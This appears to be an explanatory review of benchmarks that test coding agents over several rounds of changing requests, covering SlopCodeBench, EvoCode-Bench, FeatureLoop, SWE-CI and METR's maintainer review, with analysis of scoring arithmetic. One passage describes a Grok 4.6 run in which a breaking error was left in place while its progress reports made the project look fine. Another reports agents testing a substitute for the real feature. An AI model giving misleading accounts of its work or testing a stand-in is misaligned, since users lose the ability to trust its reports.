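The first folder, *y₀*, is empty. An early decision can therefore affect a later checkpoint only through the code.

After each checkpoint, hidden tests check whether the program meets the new request and all earlier ones. They interact with the program only through commands or web requests. Orlanski and colleagues want the agent to decide how to organise its code, and a test that called a particular function by name would reveal the structure the researchers expected.

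Some multi-step tests insert a correct reference solution before each new step. This seems fairer because a mistake at the second step can't spoil the third, but the test then measures separate additions to somebody else's program. A multi-session test is meant to study how the agent's earlier code affects its later work. Suppose the agent's first version of the block game keeps the whole world in one browser tab. If the researchers replace it with a well-designed version before asking for a second player, the agent's shortcut won't make that request any harder.

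### A search tool in five checkpoints

One of the 36 problems, code_search, asks for a tool that searches source code:

- **C1:** Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. Print the file, line and column of each match.
- **C2:** Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let each rule name the languages it applies to.
- **C3:** Search for patterns in the structure of the code. In these patterns, a name such as $X stands for any single piece of code.
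- **C4:** Add rules that select parts of the code by their type, and automatic fixes for what the rules find.
- **C5:** Support Go, Rust and Java.

At C1, the agent only needs a short loop that opens each Python file and searches for each rule's text. At C2, it can keep the loop and add a few file extensions to a list. But at C3, a user might search for "$X == $X" to find every place where a program compares something with itself. The loop only matches characters, so it can't reliably find where a long expression with nested brackets begins and ends. The tool needs a parser for each language to turn source code into a tree of its parts.

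At C3, the agent could rebuild the tool with a separate component for each language and one search method that works with all of them. At C5, it would then mostly need to write three more components. It could instead keep the old loop and add a second search method, with a branch to choose between them. That is less work at C3, but the agent may have to deal with both methods when it adds fixes at C4 and find every place that mentions a language at C5. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues show, a function had grown to 117 lines by C5, with a branch for each kind of rule.

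The announcement of the benchmark's first release, *slop code bench*, describes repeated runs of this problem with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and GPT-5.2. Almost every run passed the first two checkpoints, but none passed the third, which required structural patterns, or any later one. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort still passed about 82% of the individual tests on average. Results also varied more between runs with the same model and settings as the work went on. Across three problems, the spread in test pass rates rose from 12% of the average at the first checkpoint to 31% at the last. Someone who posted the best of these runs would have shown a typical result after the second checkpoint, but could have shown an unusually good one after the fifth.

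### Strict, isolated and core success

SlopCodeBench scores each checkpoint in three ways. Strict success means that the program passes every test from the current and all earlier checkpoints. Isolated success means that it passes all the tests for the current checkpoint, even if it fails earlier ones. Core success means that it passes the tests of behaviour that the current specification explicitly describes or shows. Isolated success also requires sensible handling of errors and of unusual cases that the agent has to infer.

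The strict score can fall even if the agent is just as good at the last checkpoint as at the first, so a falling score is not evidence that the code is getting harder to change. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of meeting each new request perfectly, never breaks anything old, and never repairs an earlier mistake. Its isolated score stays at 70%, but its strict score falls from 70% at the first checkpoint to 49% at the second and 17% at the fifth, because an early mistake counts against it at every later checkpoint.

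The isolated and core scores are better evidence, and they fell too. Across the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, core success dropped from 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of the problems to 35.5% at the end. Core success was 2.5 times as common as isolated success at the start and 5.4 times as common at the end, which implies that isolated success fell from about 26% to about 7%. Some of this decline may be because the later requests are inherently harder. The average cost of a checkpoint also more than doubled.

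No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Those 29 were spread over 18 problems, an average of fewer than two each. GPT-5.5 scored much higher on the less demanding measures, with 28.1% isolated and 66.8% core. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3%, but a strict score of only 9.7%. A user who tried only the main features of these programs would often have been satisfied.

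### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Two programs can pass the same tests although one is much harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds roughly one more. Each function then gets a mass that also depends on its length in source lines of code (SLOC):

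mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 5 × √25 = 25 each. Only the large one exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. If the agent split it into several functions that each had a complexity below 10, erosion would fall to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions.

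Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code / all lines of code

The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a check that can't affect the result or a variable that the program uses only once. A program's verbosity is the share of its lines that are duplicates or that a rule flags, counting each line only once. If a 1,000-line program has 300 flagged lines and 200 duplicated ones, with 100 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 0.4.

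Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth, the agent had replaced this with a handwritten loop that repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

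### Comparing agents' code with human projects

Human programmers also let code decay, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects in the same way, sampling up to 30 versions from each project's history. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the latest versions of the human projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human histories with enough data. The agents' erosion rose about five times as much per checkpoint as the human projects' did per sampled version.

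The contrast is smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human projects, compared with 75.5% for the agents. It rose much more slowly in the human projects, however.

The rates of decay are hard to compare, because a checkpoint and a sampled version represent different amounts of work. Each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, new program. Two neighbouring samples from a human project might be a week or a year apart, and the project may be so large that a new feature hardly changes its average. The human sample also includes only projects that somebody still maintains, so it leaves out those abandoned because their code became so bad. However, average erosion was 0.33 in obscure hobby projects and 0.37 in the most popular ones, so the human average doesn't seem to depend on a few famous, carefully reviewed projects.

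The study did not have programmers attempt the same 36 problems under the same conditions, which would have been a better comparison. It therefore shows that agents' code looked different from typical maintained code, but not that a person given the same surprise requests, with no memory of the last session, would have written tidier code.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt told agents only to implement a program that completely met the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models with two alternative prompts that asked for better code. One prompt told the agent to avoid huge functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The other told it to plan first, write a simple solution, and then tidy it up.

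Both prompts produced much cleaner code. With the prompt that listed faults to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human projects' 0.34, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to that of the human projects. The agents' high erosion is therefore partly default behavior that a paragraph of instructions can change.

The code started out better with these prompts, but it still got worse as the agents extended it, at much the same rate as before (about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average). The exception was GPT-5.4 with the list of faults, whose code improved from start to finish. Neither prompt helped any model pass more checkpoints by the strict measure. GPT-5.5's strict successes fell from 29 to 18 with the list of faults and to 16 with the planning prompt, though with so few runs, some of the drop may be chance. The prompts also raised the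 cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

### Whether messy code causes later failures

An appendix to the *SlopCodeBench* paper reports almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint, although programs with high erosion should fail more often if erosion makes code harder to extend. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with the pass rate (−0.212) and predicted the next checkpoint's cost much better than erosion did. Long code may not cause the failures, however, because programs are usually longest at the late checkpoints, where the requests may also be hardest.

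It's fair to say the code eroded, but erosion is a poor explanation for the agents' failures. A 240-line function with 92 paths may bother a human reader more than it bothers an agent, but SlopCodeBench doesn't test human readers.

A more direct approach is to give an agent the same task twice, once on top of a person's code and once on top of an agent's. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two similar benchmarks. For each task, the researchers deleted the contents of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the human original had passed and did not already solve the task. The same agent then attempted the task on both versions. The reference solution is useful here because the researchers compare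 it with the agent's own code instead of substituting it throughout.

Agents usually did worse on code written by agents than on code written by humans. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% of tasks to 32.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 46.3% to 38.6% on the same benchmark. Most of the other drops were smaller, and in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did as well or better on agents' code. Overall, there were 454 cases in which an agent succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other, and in 64.3% of them it succeeded with the human version.

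As with erosion, the usual measures of complexity and length mostly failed to explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, a rewritten function might accept an empty value that the original rejected. Existing tests would still pass, but a later change could depend on the rejection.

The human code had some advantages. Maintainers had written the real fix, and probably many of its tests, for that code, and the models may have seen the code, fix and tests in training. Still, Patel and colleagues found an effect after only one round of rewriting, while an agent in SlopCodeBench may build on its own decisions seven times. Their models were also older, so the size of the effect may have changed.

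### Flat scores in late 2026

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's current leaderboard, listed 34 runs by late November 2026. Newer models had barely raised the best strict score:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
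| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to three checkpoints out of 196. At medium effort, it had exactly the same strict score as GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 actually did slightly worse at extra-high effort than at medium, 12.8% against 14.3%, so a gap of three checkpoints is well within what a change of settings can produce. (The leaderboard didn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.)

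A claim that the newest models write more concise code than people do would need better evidence than the page's figures. The page lists GPT-6 Astra's verbosity as 0.158, below the human average of 0.19, but the same row puts the share of lines flagged as wasteful at 82.6%. Verbosity as the page defines it can't be lower than that share, so at least one column must measure something else. The page also lists 205 distinct rules instead of 137.

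The flat strict scores are surprising given how steeply scores rose on SWE-bench Pro. But from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, core success rose by 16 points and isolated success by 12, so Anthropic's newer model was clearly better at meeting new requests on top of its own code. This suggests it would be too pessimistic to conclude that models have improved at single changes but not at working with their own earlier decisions.

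The strict score may not show this progress because one failed test fails the whole checkpoint. If each checkpoint adds 100 tests and a program has an independent 99% chance of passing each one, it has a 37% chance of passing them all at the first checkpoint and less than a 1% chance at the fifth, when there are 500. With a 99.9% chance of passing each test, those figures become 90% and 61%. These numbers are invented and real tests aren't independent, but the example shows how a strict score can stay low for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

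The tests may also limit how well agents can score. If a hidden test requires something that the specification doesn't support, an agent can strictly pass that checkpoint only by luck, and the same test counts against it at every later checkpoint. SlopCodeBench deliberately leaves some cases for the agent to infer. In code_search, for instance, the order of certain matches at C3 appears only in an example. A careful programmer might well notice it, but a reasonable inference can be hard to tell from a guess.

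The choice of problems makes this worry more serious. Orlanski and colleagues removed any problem that frontier agents could solve in one shot. This is sensible for a difficult test, but it means the scores don't show how often agents fail on ordinary programming projects. It also makes faulty problems more likely to remain, because no agent can solve a problem with an impossible test. The researchers did look for ambiguous tests by having an agent attempt each checkpoint, and reviewers confirmed that every problem was solvable in principle. But careful people can still miss many faults, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because of broken tasks.

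Without knowing what competent programmers would score, nobody can say how much of the flatness comes from the models and how much from the tests. If programmers passed 90% of the checkpoints under strict scoring, the agents' 16% would indicate a serious weakness, but if programmers passed 30%, the agents' score would mostly reflect a very strict test. It would help to have even a handful of programmers attempt five or six problems, and to list the hidden tests that every model fails so that outsiders could compare them with the specifications.

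The low strict scores are good evidence that agents rarely get every detail right over several unsupervised changes, but weak evidence that they have stopped improving. SlopCodeBench agents also never find out that they failed a test. In normal use, the demanding user would probably notice after the second request that her saved worlds were missing their water, and would say so before asking for anything else. EvoCode-Bench and FeatureLoop include a simulated user who can respond.

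### Tests built from real project histories

Researchers can use changes made to real projects instead of inventing requests. These tests are more realistic in that maintainers needed the features, but the agent usually starts from code that people designed rather than its own.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each based on a release from one of seven Python projects. The agent gets the code of one release and the notes for the next, and must make all the changes at once. On average, the real change touched 21 files, and 874 tests check the result. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of these tasks. The paper's text gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its table shows that GLM-4.7 scored 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in the other. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 39%.

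SWE-EVO shows that large code changes are harder for agents than small ones. It doesn't test whether an agent can keep extending code it designed itself, because each task starts from human-written code and ends after one round of changes.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by letting the agent's changes accumulate. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and aims at a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent, the architect, reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the code the previous round produced. The architect can therefore see what the code must do to pass the final tests, which SlopCodeBench never allows.

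The main measure, EvoScore, gives more weight to later rounds. If *a(cᵢ)* is the progress towards the target after round *i*, with 1 for complete success and negative values for code that is worse than at the start, then:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, the score is a simple average. With a larger γ, an agent gains less from quick early progress and more from code that still works at the end. For progress of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three rounds, the score is 0.5 with γ = 1 and about 0.63 with γ = 2.

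Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones on SWE-CI, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. This is further reason to doubt that the flat strict scores on SlopCodeBench mean a general lack of progress. But regressions remained common. Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided doing so in more than half. Regressions were probably more common because Chen and colleagues did not let the programmer agent run tests. In ordinary use, a coding agent can run the existing tests after each change and repair what it broke.

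In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents also build on their own earlier changes to real projects. The researchers grouped the commits of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and recorded which ones depend on which. Models that scored above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when working through a stream of milestones, and no model completed more than 13.4% of milestones without any fault. The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate as the projects went on, but they were held back by the growing number of old features they had broken and not repaired, some of which later milestones needed.

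## Tests in which the user changes requirements and reports faults

When the demanding user returns to her block game, she might ask for a new feature, such as a second player. She might also reverse an earlier decision, as she did with the size of the blocks, or report a fault, such as saved worlds that have lost their water. SlopCodeBench covers only requests for new features. Reversals are awkward for an agent because the old behaviour may be spread over many files, and checks that were correct become wrong. Fault reports give the agent new information, but usually only about a symptom.

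### What users do in recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their conversations with agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of their prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask a question only about 3% of the time.

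Most of these developers seem to have got roughly what they wanted, but they had to keep correcting the agent to get it. The researchers had a language model rate how well each session met the user's requests, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100. People who rated 100 of the sessions gave similar scores. The records may also miss sessions that developers gave up on. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59 instead of 73.

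Users seldom changed their overall goal. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who wants the same thing throughout and corrects the details. The researchers classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. They may well have put a session with one small reversal in another category, but fault reports and detailed corrections are clearly a bigger part of ordinary use than changes of direction.

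Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. Users chose not to commit about 30% of it, and agents rewrote much of the remainder themselves. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65.0% ended up in commits. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect either better code or less careful users. The developers in the sample are early adopters who agreed to record their work in public, so other users may behave differently.

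### EvoCode-Bench

In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total, and tested 13 leading models of spring 2026 on them. The agent keeps the same files and conversation from the first round to the last. The user is a fixed script, so every agent faces the same requests, as a fair comparison requires. In 110 of the rounds, the user corrects or overturns something from an earlier round.

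One 15-round task asks for a program that processes tables of data and always produces the same output from the same input. The first version stores checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, in separate files. At round 5, the user asks for a different kind of checksum, stored in the program's main record. At round 10, she renames the field that holds it and asks for a command to compare two of these records. At round 15, she changes the checksums in another part of the program. Each request sounds small, but the tests at round 15 also check every earlier requirement that still applies.

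If the program fails any test, the task ends and all remaining rounds count as failures. This is called fail-stop scoring. Each agent gets four attempts at every task. If *rₐ,ᵢ* is 1 when attempt *a* passes round *i* and 0 otherwise, then the multi-round score for a task with *N* rounds is:

MT@4 = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₐ rₐ,ᵢ

An attempt ends at its first failure, so MT@4 measures the share of rounds that the best of the four attempts passed. If the attempts pass 2, 3, 3 and 6 of ten rounds, the task's score is 60%. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all tasks.

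The single-round score, SR, is the share of rounds the agent passes when it doesn't have to build on its own earlier work. Before each round, the researchers install a correct solution to all the earlier rounds, and the agent gets one attempt at the new request.

| Model | SR | MT@4 | Gap in points | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 22.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 22.0 | 38.5% |
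| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.9 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 36.2% | 27.7 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% | 4.6% | 39.5 | 0% |

For 12 of the 13 agents, SR, which scores single rounds, was between 22 and 40 points higher than MT@4, which scores whole tasks. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on SR but third on MT@4. This change is not very reliable, because Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.7 in SR by only about five rounds, and a ten-point difference in MT@4 is fewer than three of the 26 tasks.

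The lowest-scoring agents mostly failed early, with 57.4% of their failed attempts ending in the first fifth of the task, compared with 14.4% for the top group. In every group, the usual cause was a requirement that the agent hadn't implemented. Stronger agents got far enough to run into other problems as well. In rounds that corrected earlier behaviour, 11.2% of failures were regressions, compared with 2.4% in rounds that only added something. In rounds that overturned an earlier requirement, 14.9% of failures came from keeping the behaviour that the user had replaced.

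Agents averaged 50.1% on MT@4 in the four tasks that kept the current requirements in a document inside the project, against about 21% in the rest. There were only four such tasks, and they may just have been easier, but a user can try a written specification with little effort.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's own code. But like SlopCodeBench's strict score, a fail-stop score falls even if the agent's ability never declines. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of ten rounds, however messy its code is. Its SR is 90%. Its chance of reaching and passing round *i* in one attempt is 0.9ⁱ, so its average fail-stop score is:

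(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) / 10 = 58.6%

Everything goes right only about 35% of the time, as with the demanding user's ten requests. The gap between 90% and 59% is 31 points, well within the range the researchers observed.

Taking the best of four attempts changes this a lot if the attempts fail independently. The chance that at least one of them passes round *i* is 1 − (1 − 0.9ⁱ)⁴. Averaged over the ten rounds, that gives an MT@4 of 94%, and the agent finishes 82% of tasks. MT@4 would then be higher than SR. An SR even ten points higher than MT@4 would need further explanation.

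If the agent fails the same round every time, however, four attempts get no further than one, and MT@4 stays at 59%. So the arithmetic alone can produce anything from a 31-point gap to a small advantage for MT@4, depending on how often failures repeat.

First-round failures seem to repeat often. In the first round there is no earlier code to install, so the single-round test is another attempt at the same job. When an agent had failed the first round of the multi-round test, its single-round attempt succeeded only 15% of the time.

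The same calculation applies to Claude Opus 4.6. With a constant 78.9% chance of success per round and nine rounds, close to the average for a task, it would score about 37% if its failures always repeated and 74% if they were independent. Its actual score of 44.0% lies between the two, so the 35-point drop from 78.9% could have appeared without any harm from its own earlier code.

The decline over successive rounds has the same weakness. Averaged over all the agents, MT@4 fell from 46.7% at round 1 to 26.9% at round 3 and 21.3% at round 5, while SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. The fall in MT@4 is poor evidence that agents get worse, because passing round 5 in the multi-round test means passing all five rounds, while SR counts only the fifth. Dividing each multi-round figure by the one before gives the share of those still passing that also passed the next round. It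 was 78% at round 2, 74% at round 3, 85% at round 4 and 93% at round 5. These figures don't show that agents improve as they go, because easy tasks and strong agents are more likely to reach the later rounds.

In 57% of the paper's failed multi-round records, the same model could solve the round when it started from correct code. The percentage is based on 21,234 failed rounds from 3,657 logged runs. A run stops at its first failure, so the agents never attempted most of the rounds counted as failed.

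There is still some evidence of real decline. A minority of the failures are regressions or leftover old behaviour, which an agent starting from correct code would have had less opportunity to produce. The three lowest-scoring agents also did worse with four attempts than the constant-chance calculation predicts for one, perhaps partly because the first round asks for a lot of new code. The experiment by Patel and colleagues is better evidence, because it gave agents the same task on top of both human code and agents' code. Shen and colleagues have released the data needed for a similar comparison on EvoCode-Bench. For example, one could compare the result of each attempt that reached round 6 with the same model's single-round result on the same task.

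### FeatureLoop

When a program fails at round 4, the user normally says what went wrong and expects a repair. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced FeatureLoop in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* to measure what happens next. It has 61 tasks, each with two to eight stages, in 34 existing open-source projects. In October 2026 they reported results for 12 recent models, all working in Claude Code.

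In a six-stage task, the user asks for changes to Excalidraw, a program for drawing diagrams. She first asks for a menu that can add shapes to a selected one. She then wants an arrow joining each new shape to the old one, and next wants the arrow to follow when she drags either shape. Later stages add converting one shape into another, blur effects, and using a shape to crop whatever lies above it. The program's original features and those added in earlier stages must keep working.

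Each model did every task in three ways:

- **Everything at the start:** the agent receives the complete specification and has one session to meet it.
- **Staged requests:** the agent receives one stage at a time and responds once to each. Nobody tells it about faults.
- **Staged requests with corrections:** after a failed stage, the agent also receives a fault report, and it has up to two chances to repair the code before the next request.

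Another language model writes the fault reports from the test results. Each report describes at most two problems in words a user might choose, such as an arrow that stays behind when its shape moves. The final tests are the same in all three cases.

On average, the models completed 40.3% of tasks when everything was specified at the start, 51.6% when requests came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. GPT-6 Astra did best in all three conditions, at 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%. Grok 4.6 gained far more from corrections than Astra did, rising from 37.7% to 63.9%. Both average increases are fairly secure, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 19 points for staging and 8 to 17 points for corrections.

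It's less clear why staging helped. An agent that receives five requests also gets five chances to look at the code again, and it does more work. The average run used 6.9 million tokens when the agent received all the requests at the start, 12.1 million with staged requests and 17.8 million with corrections. GPT-6 Astra used five times as many tokens when the requests were staged, and gained 9.8 points. But Grok 4.6 gained the same 9.8 points with only 19% more tokens, so extra effort may not be the whole explanation. To find out, researchers could give an agent the full specification and then tell it several times to check its work and continue.

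In 119 cases, a model failed a task with staged requests alone but completed it in the version with corrections. In 57 of these, the successful run never received a fault report, so the model did better the second time without one. In another 28 cases, the model completed the task with staged requests alone but failed it in the version with corrections. The net gain of 91 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of corrections, but any single before-and-after comparison could easily be luck.

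### Repairs that fail and features that break

When a stage failed and the agent received fault reports, it got everything requested so far working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time (113 of 733 stages). Nearly all of these repairs came on the first correction. The repair rate can be this low despite a 12-point rise in completed tasks because the stages overlap. A fault that the agent never repairs can make every later stage fail, so one bug in a six-stage task may count six times.

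The failures were also concentrated in a few tasks. Nine tasks in TypeScript, a language widely used for web applications, accounted for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and the agents recovered only 14 of those 354. They recovered 26% of the failed stages in the other tasks. Of the runs that needed at least one fault report, 27.5% ended with everything working. These figures are still low, but they come from tests in which the user mentions at most two symptoms and gives up after two corrections. A real user could paste in the error message or keep asking.

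Of 642 requirements that an agent had met and that the tests checked again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed. GPT-6 Astra still met all 57 of its requirements, while Grok 4.6 no longer met 13 of its 46. Models with similar total scores can therefore differ in ways that matter to the user. Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 completed nearly the same number of tasks with corrections, but Grok broke more working features, and GLM used about seven times as many tokens per completed task.

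In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat application after a fault report, then introduced an error in the second stage that stopped the application from working. Over the next four stages, the agent added profiles, themes and other features but left the error in place. At the end, one of the six requirements worked. A reader of the agent's progress reports or the growing code could easily have thought the project was going well.

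Feng and colleagues examined all 263 failed runs in which corrections were available. In 75.3% of them, the agent either hadn't tested the feature as the user would use it or had tested a substitute. For example, an agent might test a function that merges settings and find that it works, while the program's live interface still calls the old function. The user then reports the same fault again, and the agent doesn't see why. Better testing by the agent might therefore help more than better explanations from the user.

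### Instructions spread over several messages

An earlier, widely cited experiment seems to contradict FeatureLoop's finding that staged requests help. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into fragments. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per message. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

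The 15 models did 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in fragments over several messages than when they received it all at once. On short Python functions, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6% to 72.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 78.0% to 65.6%. Splitting the instruction into fragments caused little of the drop by itself, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the fragments as a list in a single message.

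Each model attempted every instruction ten times, so the researchers could separate its best results from its reliability. They measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability.

The models often answered too early. They guessed the missing details, produced a full solution, and then kept parts of it after later messages showed the guesses were wrong. Repeating all the fragments in a final message helped only partly. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction, 59.1% with fragments, and 76.6% with fragments and the final repetition.

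These were chat models from early 2025 or before, and they could not run their code or inspect files. FeatureLoop's agents could do both, so its results are more relevant to today's coding agents. The requests also differed, because a fragment of the snowball problem has no correct answer until the rest arrives, whereas an agent can finish and test "add a menu for creating shapes". Both results are consistent with the advice to ask for one feature at a time but describe each feature fully.

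### Why a one-shot can look easy

FeatureLoop also shows how much the difficulty of a single response depends on what the user specifies. With staged requests, the first response satisfied the opening request in 75.3% of runs. When the same models received the complete specification at the start, they satisfied all of it in 40.3% of runs. The opening requests averaged 1.15 groups of requirements, and the complete specifications averaged 4.11.

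The code written for the opening request already met every later requirement in only 14 of 732 runs, all of them on two tasks. This was hardly the agents' fault, because the researchers judged that an agent could have foreseen only 16 of the 147 later groups of requirements in enough detail to build them safely in advance.

A typical showcase looks easy because it stops after something like the opening request, and nobody then asks for the arrow to follow the shape. But for a job with many requirements, the one-shot was the hardest of FeatureLoop's three conditions, although it also gave the agent the fewest turns and tokens. A presenter who published a long specification and then met all of it from a single prompt would be showing something that even GPT-6 Astra managed on only 59% of these tasks.

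## Whether the finished work is accepted and used

A maintainer may reject code that passes every test if other people would struggle to change it, and a client may turn down a game that runs perfectly if it looks poorly made. Even accepted software may have hardly any users. Researchers have studied all of these outcomes, but less often than they have run tests, because studying them requires someone to read the code or open the files.

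### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would also satisfy the people who run the projects. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were turning away good work. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 issues. (OpenAI found far more faulty tests when it gave up on the benchmark, but it had reviewed only troublesome issues.)

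The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the models' code than a real review would be.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes for issues in the benchmark that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average they rated the changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably about details.

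Maintainers accept only 68% of human fixes, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If a model's fixes pass the tests on 74% of issues and maintainers accept them on 34%, the raw gap is 40 points. Dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which reduces the gap to 24 points.

Across the five real models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The jobs were also small, with the human versions changing only about 17 lines on average.

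The 68% is uncertain because it comes from just 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects, and this would have made the baseline too high. But the gap is very probably real, since it would disappear only if maintainers refused more than 60% of the human changes.

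The maintainers' main reason for each refusal was that the change didn't properly fix the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. How often each reason came up differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also more often found that its passing fixes didn't really work. They accepted Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the fixes they refused now passed the tests and failed only on code quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate didn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect.

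METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The 47 human changes were the versions the projects had finally accepted, so METR was in effect comparing agents' first drafts with people's final ones. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The *SlopCodeBench* experiments partly support this, since agents wrote much cleaner code when prompted to.

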